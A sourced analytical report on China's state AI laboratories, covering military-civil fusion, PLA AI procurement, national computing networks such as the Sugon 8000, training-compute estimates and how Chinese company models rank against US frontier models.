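### Wuhan: teaching an AI in a city

Two groups of state-funded researchers in the central Chinese city of Wuhan are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people at most mental tasks. They want the AI to learn partly from life in the city. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study for CSET (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), describes the project as a likely model for the rest of China.

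The first group consists of the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone. In May 2021 they announced a general AI platform for Wuhan's industry, science and commerce. The second group, an institute led by Peking University, arrived in November 2022 to build a "large-scale social simulator". This is a virtual society of many interacting software agents, intended to let officials test a policy before applying it to real people.

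Zhu Songchun, the second institute's chief scientist, left the University of California, Los Angeles, to run a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing. He argues that a model trained on a fixed collection of text will never become generally intelligent. He thinks an AI should instead be "embodied" in a real or simulated environment, where it observes its surroundings, uses built-in values to judge which outcomes are better, acts, and learns from the result.

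| Part of the project | In place by spring 2025 | Planned or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan AI Computing Center | 400 petaFLOPS, up from 100 in 2021 | 30,000 petaFLOPS across the whole city during 2025 |
| Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and other data | Version 3.0, with a claimed 100 billion parameters | Growth into general AI |
| Services for industry | About 300 companies served by the centre | AI throughout the local economy |
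| Social simulator | Version 1.0, presented in October 2024 | Help in running very large cities, including monitoring population flows |
| Geographical reach | Wuhan | The whole country |

The evidence for the infrastructure and the industrial customers is firmer than the evidence for the simulator. The figure of 30,000 petaFLOPS looks optimistic, though, since a newspaper headline from December 2024 put the entire province at just over 10,000. In their summary, Hannas and colleagues say the institutes are already deploying the simulator to extend AI to all aspects of daily life. Their evidence is mainly the developers' announcements, and Zhu himself talked about its uses in the future tense. The study includes no case of a Wuhan official using the simulator to make a decision.

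The role of Party values is also not entirely clear. Hannas and colleagues write that the developers give the AI values partly to protect the Party's priorities, and that these values keep what it learns and produces in line with the Party's needs. But "value" is also a technical term for the number an AI assigns to an outcome when it chooses between actions. A robot that prefers a full battery to an empty one has values in this sense. The developers quoted in the study talk about "value-driven" AI without listing the values. These probably still include political values, because Chinese rules already require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a system that advises officials on how opinions spread would be far more sensitive than a chatbot.

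Researchers at Tsinghua University have built a related simulator and used it to study, among other things, how inflammatory messages spread. A government could use the findings to calm a dangerous rumour or suppress a justified complaint. Zhu plays down any connection between the Wuhan simulator and the "city brain" systems that Chinese authorities use for surveillance.

In this project, the Party set a broad goal, and ambitious scientists persuaded officials that their own method would reach it, rather than simply carrying out orders. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, traces Zhu's Beijing institute to 2020, when the city's Party committee guided its creation and two ministries backed it. Researchers in Beijing then proposed embodied AI as a route to AGI in 2021, and Wuhan gave them a place to try it. The simulator already existed when the State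 Council called for more "AI social experiments" in 2025. That call may have nothing to do with Zhu's work, since the phrase usually refers to studies of how real AI systems affect people.

### Qiyuan Laboratory and its general

Qiyuan Laboratory is in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. Its head, Liao Xiangke, is a major general in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) who also oversees the Tianhe supercomputers at the military's National University of Defense Technology. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, appoints and removes senior officers, so it has power over Liao's career regardless of who formally appointed him to Qiyuan.

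The laboratory lists its size on a recruitment site as 1,000 to 2,000 people, though this may just be one of the site's standard brackets. Liao said in November 2024 that its main focus was large language models. It has also been hiring for work on brain-computer interfaces, which let a person's nervous system communicate directly with a machine. By early 2023 it had set up a department for "bio-intelligence" platforms. Over the next two years it advertised for brain-imaging specialists and for biologists and computer scientists with a background in neuroscience. By March 2025 it was recruiting interns for brain-computer interfaces and a supervisor for an animal-testing facility.

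China Brief concludes that Qiyuan appears to be the Chinese laboratory most focused on this technology. That may be too strong, given what Liao said about language models. Job advertisements are good evidence of what an employer wants to do, but they do not show whether it hired the people it wanted or whether their experiments worked. Other Beijing researchers have more public results. In March 2025, state media reported that doctors had implanted a chip called Beinao-1 to help patients who had lost the ability to speak.

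None of the advertisements described by China Brief mentions a military use, though some are easy to imagine, such as controlling a drone or detecting when a pilot is tired. The staff's secrecy is stronger evidence of sensitive work. On a Chinese professional networking site, only a few people identify themselves as present or past Qiyuan employees, mostly former interns and personnel officers. Some of this may be caution by people who hope to travel or study in the West, but at a laboratory of this size with a general in charge, it probably also reflects secrecy rules.

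Qiyuan offers joint doctoral training with Harbin Institute of Technology, Peng Cheng's original host, and draws on more than 50 doctoral supervisors from Tsinghua and other partners. A student can do a degree at a civilian university while working on problems chosen by a laboratory under an army officer. In 2021, Qiyuan worked with a research centre of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences and other partners on a study of how American national laboratories manage resources shared between agencies.

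### How military needs enter civilian research

China has tried to combine civilian and military technology for decades. The present policy, military-civil fusion, dates from 2007 and became a central part of Xi's defence programme. Officials now use the phrase less in public. In 2023 Xi introduced a broader idea that Cheung calls national strategic integration, which would combine the most strategic parts of the economy, science, the military and the security services. Cheung found very little public information on how it works. Besides the science commission, a group under the Central Military Commission handles defence technology, and a separate Party commission handles dual-use work.

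Military priorities can reach a laboratory through its people, as at Qiyuan, or through shared equipment. The Wuhan Supercomputing Center, next to the city's AI centre, lists national defence among the fields it serves, and Peng Cheng's cyber range could train soldiers as easily as civilians. Researchers can also take on classified projects while publishing open work on related subjects. At Central South University in Changsha, members of a materials group that often publishes with Americans have led defence programmes, some of them secret.

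The most formal route is a defence laboratory inside a civilian institution. Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, a study for the Center for Research Security & Integrity (CRSI), distinguish four types:

- defence science and technology key laboratories, set up by the state defence-industry agency and the military's equipment department
- "core discipline" laboratories, mostly at the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with close ties to the defence industry
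- "Type B" laboratories, which the education ministry supervises but certifies as working mainly on defence
- state key laboratories that the defence-industry agency supervises although "defence" is missing from their titles

The China Aerospace Studies Institute's 2025 directory lists 98 laboratories, all of the first type. The first edition missed at least three in seven of them, so more may remain undiscovered. The researchers looked for each laboratory's research topics, funding, equipment, leaders and foreign partners, but did not try to judge the quality of its research. The directory therefore shows that the military has a large presence in Chinese science, but not how much the military benefits from that research.

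Civilian and defence key laboratories may soon become harder to tell apart and count, because the Chinese government is expected to merge them into the new system of national key laboratories.

### American papers with Chinese defence laboratories

Stoff and colleagues measured how often American scientists work with such laboratories. They searched for papers published between January 2019 and July 2025 that had at least one author at an American institution and one at a Chinese defence laboratory. They left out papers with more than 15 authors, whose contributors may hardly know one another. They found 1,793 papers involving 45 defence laboratories, and 313 of the papers acknowledged US federal funding. Researchers from ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories took part. Argonne, near Chicago, had the most federally funded papers of the ten, with 19.

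The grants behind the 313 papers were worth $943.5 million, nearly 72 percent of it from the National Science Foundation. This is the full value of the grants, about $3 million a paper. It must be far more than the American government spent on the joint research, because a large grant can support dozens of papers, most of them with no Chinese author. The study calls the total an underestimate because some papers do not identify their grants, and the grants may well be worth more.

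The choice of laboratories is another problem. The study was meant to cover only laboratories that China officially designates for defence, but there is no current authoritative source for the designation of its largest entry, Central South University's State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy. Stoff and colleagues infer the designation from the laboratory's work for military aerospace and accuse China of hiding it. They may be right, but the laboratory accounts for 285 of the 1,793 papers and about a quarter of those with federal funding. Many of its papers came from collaboration with a single professor's group at the University of Tennessee, which appears to have worked with the Chinese team since before 2010.

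The National Key Laboratory of Computational Physics is a much clearer case. It is part of an institute that simulates nuclear weapons. Its researchers wrote 62 papers with Americans, and 22 of those papers acknowledged federal money. A funding agency probably wouldn't support that knowingly, and the laboratories' uninformative names may be one reason it happens. Only two of the 45 laboratories use the word "defense" in any English version of their name.

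Peng Cheng, Zhejiang Lab and Shanghai AI Laboratory belong to none of the four categories. Stoff and colleagues warn that this means little, since many laboratories without a defence title do classified work. A laboratory's title alone is therefore not enough to show whether it works for the army.

### What the PLA buys, and from whom

Procurement records show more directly what the military gets from civilians. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, another CSET study (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The purchases included drones, translation software, simulators and logistics systems. The 2,090 contracts with published prices totaled $535.5 million, a tiny part of China's military spending. The number of notices from May to December was a fifth higher in 2024 than in 2023.

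The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that won at least two and sorted them by self-reported ownership.

| Type of supplier | Number | Total value, where published | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

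The third group won 423 contracts, almost half of which went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Seven Sons. The academy's Institute of Automation, which leads one half of the Wuhan project, won five. One was for algorithms to process audio, and another was for detecting magnetic anomalies, which can help find hidden metal objects.

Some of the sellers were universities with little military reputation. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) rates Chinese institutions for security risk. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, it rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and had no entry for the other eight. East China Normal University in Shanghai, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. ASPI has since expanded its database to more than 180 institutions, according to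 The Strategist's *ASPI’s China Defence Universities Tracker* (2025).

### Is fusion weaker than it looks?

Military-civil fusion has plausibly achieved less in practice than speeches suggest. Earlier reforms to open up defence procurement had mixed results, and McFaul and colleagues report that newcomers still face high barriers while state firms enjoy protection, especially in major weapons. State-owned groups are still the main contractors for missiles and aircraft engines, according to The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026). China introduced a more ambitious successor policy in 2023, which may indicate that military-civil fusion had fallen short.

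The procurement data support this view for expensive equipment. State firms were about an eighth of the 338 suppliers but received nearly two-thirds of the published contract value. Some apparent newcomers also have old connections. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA a medium-sized combat drone. iFlytek Digital, the leading private supplier with 20 contracts, ultimately benefits executives of the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

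The sceptical view is harder to defend for software and small systems, where the market does not appear closed. Companies reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and two-thirds of these companies were less than 15 years old. They won about 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, much the same as state firms, although the true rates must be lower because each notice names only the three best bidders. The data cannot show whether the policy opened the market, because they begin in 2023, long after the reforms started, and China's private technology industry grew enormously in the meantime.

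State AI laboratories barely appear among the suppliers. Of the 55 research suppliers, 51 are universities and one seems to be the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so perhaps three at most are independent laboratories. The suppliers' locations suggest the same pattern. Only five of the 338 suppliers have their headquarters in Zhejiang, although the province has a strong AI industry and a provincial laboratory that once listed national security first among its purposes.

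This is evidence against the idea that every large Chinese laboratory routinely sells AI to the army, but weaker evidence against other kinds of military work. A government-funded laboratory has little reason to compete for a $160,000 contract. The military can give it a project directly or through a partner such as a Seven Sons university or CETC, the defence electronics group whose alleged links to Zhejiang Lab remain unproven. A classified project will not appear in a public notice.

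## National computing power and who gets to use it

Peng Cheng Laboratory can train a model on its own Cloud Brain, but most Chinese scientists have to use somebody else's computer. Since 2021, the government has been linking the country's computing centres so that a user in one city can run a job in another. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* quotes Peng Cheng's director, Gao Wen, who compares the result to electricity and says people will pay for computing power online without caring where it comes from. Chinese planners use this comparison constantly. But electricity is the same from any power station, while a program written for one chip may not run on another. The owner of a computer can also stop a user's job or copy the files, while the owner of a power station learns little about its customers.

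### Several networks, many owners

The broadest project is the National Integrated Computing Power Network, which China's main planning agency launched in 2021. It accompanies a scheme to do more of the country's computing in the west, where land and electricity are cheaper. *Intelligence-Endogenous Management Platform for Computing and Network Convergence* (Hong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which Gao co-wrote, lists eight national hubs and ten data-centre clusters in the plan.

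Peng Cheng Laboratory leads China Computing Net with Huawei. The network started in 2022 with centres in nine cities, including Beijing, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Chengdu, and ran on Huawei's chips. Its users were mainly research organisations and industrial firms (Shine, *Interconnected national AI computing network debuts*, 2022). A science ministry official called it a prototype for a national network.

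The National Supercomputing Internet went online in April 2024 under the guidance of central ministries. By July 2026 it linked more than 3.5 million ordinary processor cores and 250,000 accelerators, the chips that do most AI work, and had served 1.4 million users, including secondary school students. These figures come from *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 “超级大脑”运转起来* (2026), an article in 人民日报, the Party's main newspaper. The network's core node, in the central city of Zhengzhou, has a new machine, the Sugon 8000, with 100,000 Chinese accelerators.

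The industry ministry has its own action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, which aims to put almost all of China's public computing power on common standards by 2028. MERICS warned in about 2024 that bureaucratic infighting could lead to fragmented and wasteful investment, a reasonable worry given the overlap between these schemes. Some parts do connect, though. The Sugon 8000, for example, reaches the national network through the National Supercomputing Internet.

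Most of the computers the networks link belong to other organisations. Cities, state telecoms companies and private firms such as Alibaba and SenseTime built many of the centres, and joining a network does not transfer ownership.

### How a job finds a machine

The industry ministry's scheme has a clear published procedure, in a construction plan for its regional and industry nodes called *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*.

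1. A computing centre registers with a node and receives a unique code for its machines. The national node keeps a record.
2. The node connects to the centre through a standard interface and can then see what capacity it has.
3. A user tells the node's service centre what the job needs.
4. The service centre searches for machines and network lines that match.
5. A registered reseller, such as a cloud company or telecoms operator, sends out the job and makes sure it runs.

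Local companies and public institutions build and run the nodes. The local communications authority builds the system that issues the codes and the one that monitors security. The monitoring system collects business information from the centres, platforms, resellers and applications, and each node passes its data to the national node. Officials should therefore be able to see who is using which machines, including machines the state does not own. If they saw that a company had rented 5,000 accelerators for a month, they would not know from that alone what it was training, but they could use the information to decide where to inspect.

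Hong and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, an AI "brain" for the whole network. It would estimate how long a job would take on different machines, then send work that needs a quick answer to a nearby computer and heavy work that can wait to a distant centre. If a machine failed, it would move the job. The government or an alliance of companies would run central servers that send instructions to all the participating centres. Hong and colleagues also want owners to keep control of their own resources, but they do not explain whether the owners or the central operator would have the final say in a conflict.

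The team built a prototype and tested it on real business data from Microsoft's cloud. The prototype used the machines efficiently and seldom missed its promised service levels. But it runs on a platform for short, separate functions, so the test is good evidence of how it schedules many small tasks and gives little evidence of how it would handle a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

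### Making different chips work together

A network with many kinds of chip first needs a common unit of computing power. The Beijing company 九章云极 (DataCanvas) charges 18 yuan for "one degree of computing", which is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second for one hour (王 and 杨, 2026, *从一度电到“一度算力”*). That speed is the rated speed of Nvidia's A100 chip from 2020. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a unit based on an hour of Nvidia's later H100, with conversion factors for other chips. Chinese sellers therefore measure computing power in units of American chips that the US stopped selling to China in 2022.

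Software written for Nvidia's chips has to be adapted for Huawei's, and again for those of Hygon, the main chip supplier for the Sugon 8000. Developers can add a layer of software that translates the same model for each chip, but this often makes the model run more slowly. An official list of tasks for research teams, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, includes building a platform that hides these differences and can train a trillion-parameter model. By 2026 the platform should run steadily on 10,000 accelerators for at least 30 days, with at least 95 percent of that time used for productive training. Its inclusion on the list suggests that this was not yet routine. In April 2026, *智能算力服务研究报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2026) still described mixed chips, slow network links and poor matching of supply to demand as growing constraints.

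The easiest solution is to send each job to a centre that already has the right chips. Mixing different types of chip within one training run is much harder, because the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones at every step.

### Who pays, and who goes first

Users generally pay for what they use, and local governments subsidise many of them. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia and one of the biggest computing centres in western China, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for computing vouchers and 20 million for vouchers to use AI models, according to 廉 (2026). The National Supercomputing Internet gives new users 200 hours on one accelerator, 500 gigabytes of storage and ten million tokens of language model output. The 200 hours are enough for a student to test an idea, but a job running on 10,000 accelerators would use them up in 72 seconds.

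The rules on priority are much less clear. A press text about the Sugon 8000, 日照新闻网's *曙光8000上线首周即需求爆满，国产十万卡AI基础设施进入规模应用* (2026), says that software sorts jobs by their type, the location of their data and the state of the machine. It adds that the machine supports "major strategic tasks" and that nobody has to queue, although it has been full since its first week. A full machine can hardly avoid queues for long, because each new job has to wait or take capacity from another.

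In China, a strategic project would presumably take priority over a student's experiment, but there seems to be no public rule on who decides, how much computing time ordinary users are guaranteed, or how a scientist could appeal. The custodian of a model that depends on a shared machine may therefore not learn its priority until a higher-priority user needs the machine. The US energy laboratories, by contrast, publish the terms on which scientists compete for time.

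### Why distance hurts one large job most

If a chemist wants to test 10,000 molecules, the network can send a thousand tests to each of ten cities because each test is independent. It only has to transmit a short description of each molecule and the result, and it hardly matters if one city finishes an hour late.

Training one large model is different because the chips have to keep their weights in sync. In the usual method, each group of chips works on its own batch of text and calculates how every weight should change. The groups then average these changes, update the weights and repeat the process tens of thousands of times. For a model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes for each number, one set of changes is 400 gigabytes. A dedicated line carrying 400 gigabits a second takes eight seconds to send it. Over 50,000 updates, that adds four and a half days to training, compared with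 six months on a line carrying 10 gigabits a second.

Distance also causes a delay that extra bandwidth cannot remove. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a signal from Shenzhen to Zhengzhou, about 1,350 kilometres away, takes nearly seven milliseconds. Within the Sugon 8000, a signal takes as little as 0.9 microseconds, according to *探访国家超算互联网核心节点* (杨, 2026). The trip between the cities takes about 7,500 times as long. When a model is too big for one chip, the chips that share it must exchange partial results many times within a single update, and chips this far apart would spend nearly all their time waiting.

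Developers training a model across several sites can reduce the traffic between them by keeping each copy of the model within one site, or by letting the sites train separately for hundreds of steps before comparing weights. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centres. But these methods work best with a few big sites, similar chips and very fast private lines. They help much less with dozens of small city centres that have different chips, and those centres most need a network to bring in customers.

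### The Sugon 8000

The Sugon 8000 is China's first machine with 100,000 domestic accelerators. Its builder, Sugon (中科曙光), is a listed company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (陈, 2026) reports that Sugon declared the machine complete and connected it to the National Supercomputing Internet on 10 July 2026. According to one later report, however, formal service started in August.

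Public accounts name Sugon as the builder but do not name a legal owner. A vice-president of Sugon's subsidiary in Henan, the province around Zhengzhou, speaks for the core node, so the company probably helps to run it. It is unclear whether Sugon, the province or a central body has the authority to clear the machine of other work for one project.

There is also no official speed at a stated precision. IT之家 (2026), in *“能装一个宇宙”*, repeats the claim that the machine does in one second what all of humanity could do in 200 years. If 8.2 billion people each did one calculation a second, that would be about 52 exaFLOPS. An earlier Sugon cluster supports this figure. Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster* gives its speed as more than 5 exaFLOPS with 10,240 accelerators, so 100,000 of them would reach about 50. This is roughly 0.5 petaFLOPS per accelerator, which is plausible for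 a Chinese chip at 16-bit precision but far too high at 64-bit. If Sugon was counting 8-bit operations, the 16-bit speed would be about half as high.

LineShine, a new machine at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, became the world's fastest ranked supercomputer in June 2026, with a measured 2.198 exaFLOPS at 64 bits (TOP500, 2026). Its listed core count implies 45,360 processors. Dongarra (2026) rates each processor at 60.3 teraFLOPS (trillion operations a second) at 64 bits and 241.2 at 16 bits, which gives the machine a theoretical peak of 2.7 exaFLOPS for 64-bit physics and 10.9 for 16-bit AI work.

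Sugon designed its machine for both kinds of work. By October it was supporting more than 300 kinds of task in 26 fields, including new materials and drugs, according to IT之家. Wang and Ma (2026) reported a similar number of applications in more than 30 fields in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*. The press text from July claimed nearly 1,000 applications, so Sugon may sometimes include those that merely run on the machine. Early work included protein-folding simulations and a trillion-atom simulation of water.

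In its first weeks, the machine handled more than 150,000 jobs a day. If all 100,000 accelerators were busy around the clock, the average job used only as much computing as one accelerator provides in 16 hours. That average probably includes a few large jobs, but most customers must have been running small ones.

By October, more than 20 applications had run on the full system. AI training had not reached that scale in July, when Li Bin, a senior vice-president of Sugon, told Yang that no large model could yet run on 100,000 accelerators. He said adding them would do little for performance until engineers solved further problems. His admission is more believable because Sugon sells the machine. Leading Chinese companies had completed training runs on about 10,000 accelerators. A physical simulation is often easier to spread across many chips because each piece of simulated water or air mainly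 exchanges data with its neighbours, while in training every chip's result affects the whole model.

Sugon and the Beijing Institute of AI for Science (北京科学智能研究院) have already started work on a second machine of the same size.

### What the export controls changed

The American controls of October 2022 covered chipmaking equipment as well as advanced AI chips. A year later the US extended them to the A800 and H800, slower chips that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. MERICS describes China's computing networks as partly a response to these controls, since a country short of good chips has more reason to keep every chip busy. That is true of the networks' later growth, but the controls made an existing plan more urgent rather than starting it. The national network dates from 2021, and China Computing Net was running on Huawei chips months before October 2022. Huawei and Sugon had both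 been on the US Entity List since 2019.

Chinese builders now make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In July 2026 Huawei showed a unit of 1,024 Ascend 950 chips that together deliver one exaFLOPS at 8-bit precision (杨, 2026, *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*). That is about one petaFLOPS per chip. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, is rated about four and a half times as fast at the same precision. More chips need more cables, cooling and electricity, and every extra connection can fail during a long run. A securities analyst told 杨 that in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, this supporting equipment now costs more than the accelerators themselves.

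State laboratories that rely on Huawei or Hygon for chips have to wait for them, because the controls on chipmaking equipment still limit how many those companies can produce. Some researchers hope to avoid this limit with chips that calculate with light. Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a start-up opened a laboratory for such chips in June 2026, though its director acknowledges "fundamental scientific challenges", according to The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab as it bets on light* (2026).

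### Idle centres and a two-trillion-yuan plan

More than 30 Chinese cities were building or planning AI computing centres by March 2023, and the head of the National Data Administration warned local governments against "blind and disorderly" construction. Some of the capacity seems to have gone to waste. In *DeepSeek行业大模型算力网加速应用生态白皮书*, a white paper led by the state-backed Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, 侯, 张 and colleagues (2025) complain that the country has built a great deal of public computing power without making full use of it. Fang Lei, chairman of 九章云极, told 王 and 杨 that, apart from those who build large models, most customers seldom use more than 20 percent of the chips they rent. He compared it to renting a car for a month and driving it for two or three days. At the Zhengzhou node, the vice-president of Sugon's subsidiary said that better scheduling had raised use across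 the network from under 50 percent to full.

All three sources have something to promote. Purple Mountain develops computing networks, Fang charges by the amount of computing instead of by the month, and Sugon wants credit for its scheduling. None of them counts how many centres stand idle, and a national survey of use would be much better evidence. Their accounts are still believable together because they come from different parts of the business.

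Chip makers meanwhile report a severe shortage, and the Sugon 8000 filled up within a week. Idle chips and a shortage can exist at the same time because a company training a large model needs thousands of identical, closely connected chips, and it can't use a half-empty centre with 500 old ones for that. A network could fill that centre with small jobs, which would free some of the better machines, but it could not turn 20 such centres into one good training machine.

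In June 2026, news outlets reported that the government was drafting a much larger programme. *China plans $295B AI data center buildout* (Virata, 2026) puts the spending at about two trillion yuan ($295 billion). *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a five-year plan for a national network of data centres in which 80 percent of the technology would be Chinese. The Next Web gives 2028 as the date for the network, so the spending may continue after the main sites are connected. These reports describe a draft, and both the total and how Beijing, the provinces and companies would divide it could change. Spread evenly over five years, the spending would come to 400 billion yuan a year, about 75 times what Shenzhen's science bureau has budgeted for laboratories and related platforms in 2026. A few very large sites would be more useful for training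 than new sites in many provinces, which could repeat the earlier waste on a larger scale if they took most of the money.

### What the laboratories could train

A simple formula gives the approximate number of operations needed to train a language model:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

To make its prediction for each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more per parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, these figures apply only to the parameters active for each token.

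Huawei and Peng Cheng's PanGu-alpha, with its 200 billion parameters, saw about 40 billion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^10) = 4.8 × 10^22 operations

Huawei rates Cloud Brain II at one exaFLOPS. At 40 percent of that speed, the run would take about 33 hours on the full machine. The team used only about half of it, so on the same assumptions the run would have taken more than two and a half days. This was a small amount of training for such a large model. GPT-3, which has slightly fewer parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens.

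Companies seldom publish how much computing they use to train frontier models, so the figures for these models are estimates. The largest known training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. The biggest runs have been growing about fourfold a year, so a leading model at the end of 2026 could plausibly need 3 × 10^27. The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization.

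| Training run | Operations | Cloud Brain II (1 exaFLOPS) | Cloud Brain III when finished (16) | Sugon 8000 (about 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-alpha | 4.8 × 10^22 | 33 hours | 2 hours | 40 minutes |
| Intern-S1, the scientific training added to Qwen3 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 24 days | 36 hours | 12 hours |
| Qwen3, Alibaba's original training | 4.8 × 10^24 | 4.5 months | 9 days | 3 days |
| Largest known run of 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 40 years | 2.5 years | 9.5 months |
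| Possible frontier run, late 2026 | 3 × 10^27 | 240 years | 15 years | 5 years |

The times in the Sugon column are optimistic for the largest runs, since nobody had yet trained a model on the whole machine when Li spoke. On 10,000 of its accelerators, each run would take ten times as long. Training at 8 bits could roughly halve the times, but the formula leaves out failed runs, experiments and much of the later training by trial and error, which together can use more computing than the main run.

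A state laboratory with a machine like Cloud Brain III can comfortably train a scientific model such as Intern-S1 without outside help. Shanghai AI Laboratory started from Qwen3, so Alibaba had already done about 85 percent of the total computation. Even a laboratory with no machine could afford to rent capacity for the rest, which would cost about 34 million yuan at 九章云极's retail price if idle capacity were also billed.

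Training a frontier general model takes far more computing power than any one of these machines has. China's AI computing power totalled 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That total includes the companies' own data centres, and long-distance lines cannot make it all work as one machine. If they could, it would finish the late-2026 run in about 55 days. Cloud Brain III, when finished, will add the equivalent of 1 percent of that total.

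The government could still give one laboratory the whole Sugon 8000. A training run the size of 2025's largest would occupy the machine for nine and a half months and displace about 43 million ordinary computing jobs, many of them from the scientists the machine is meant to serve. By the end, the leading companies would probably have already overtaken the laboratory's model. It makes more sense for state laboratories to adapt the companies' open models to science, as Shanghai AI Laboratory does, but then they depend on the companies continuing to release them.

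## The companies that hold China's strongest models

Shanghai AI Laboratory built its scientific models from weights that Alibaba released for free. Alibaba is one of several companies whose models lead the Chinese rankings in late 2026, and no state laboratory is among the leaders.

### The ranking by maker

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of the index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. The score for Qwen4-Max, which came out later, is from TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro em índice* (2026).

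| Maker | Type of company | Model | Index score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Start-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | Not yet released in late October |
| Alibaba | Internet group | Qwen4-Max | 43 | Closed |
| DeepSeek | Offshoot of a hedge fund | V4.1 Flash | 32 | Open |
| Z.ai | Founded by Tsinghua researchers, listed in Hong Kong | GLM-5.3 | 32 | Open |

The order changes with the test. On Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In the week to 22 November, according to IT之家, the best Chinese model for general use was Moonshot's older Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1,488 points. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527. On the usual scale for such scores, a 39-point gap means that voters would prefer Google's answer about 56 percent of the time. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came ninth for building web pages, and models from Tencent and Xiaomi also made the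 top 30 there. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, came third among 12 Chinese models in July, behind Alibaba and Moonshot, in a ranking that 快科技 (2026) reported in *中文大模型谁最强？*

The lead also passes quickly from one company to another. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated a Moonshot model China's most capable in November 2025 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable the following spring. In June 2026 Z.ai released what was probably the strongest open model in the world, and Moonshot and Alibaba overtook it within weeks. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists more than a dozen Chinese companies with their own model families, including the food-delivery firm Meituan.

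### How far behind?

CAISI tested V4 Pro and estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public, so its estimate is more convincing. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3, a later model, was at least four months behind and probably six.

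China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent, but a percentage can mean very little here. Kimi K3's Arena score is 2.6 percent below the leader's, and adding 1,000 points to every Arena score would reduce that to 1.5 percent without changing the difference in points.

The state laboratories' distance behind the companies is harder to measure. The four Chinese models in Arena's general top 30 all come from companies, so any laboratory model on the list must rank lower. The gap can be estimated indirectly from Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S2, which dates from August 2026 but was probably built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from February. Alibaba made Qwen3.8-Max available also in August, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Training on scientific material would not normally raise Qwen3.5's general ability to the level of Qwen3.8-Max, so the laboratory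 is probably about half a year behind Alibaba, and further behind the US.

### Science is a different contest

Chinese companies' models do well on science exam questions. In CAISI's test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro solved 74 percent of one set of olympiad problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 79 percent. The Chinese models do much worse when they have to carry out research on a computer. In an Artificial Analysis test of 70 such tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed 63 percent, Kimi K3.1 Pro 34 percent and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 13 percent.

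The Chinese companies also rank in a different order on scientific reasoning. ByteDance's model was the best of the 12 in July, though it was third overall.

A state laboratory may well be ahead in specialised prediction. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's own tests, Intern-S2 beat the leading American models at predicting crystal structures and designing proteins. If those results hold up, a Chinese chemist might use a state laboratory's model to predict how a material behaves and a company's model to plan the project and write the code.

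### The distillation accusations

American officials say Chinese companies owe some of their progress to distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser has also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

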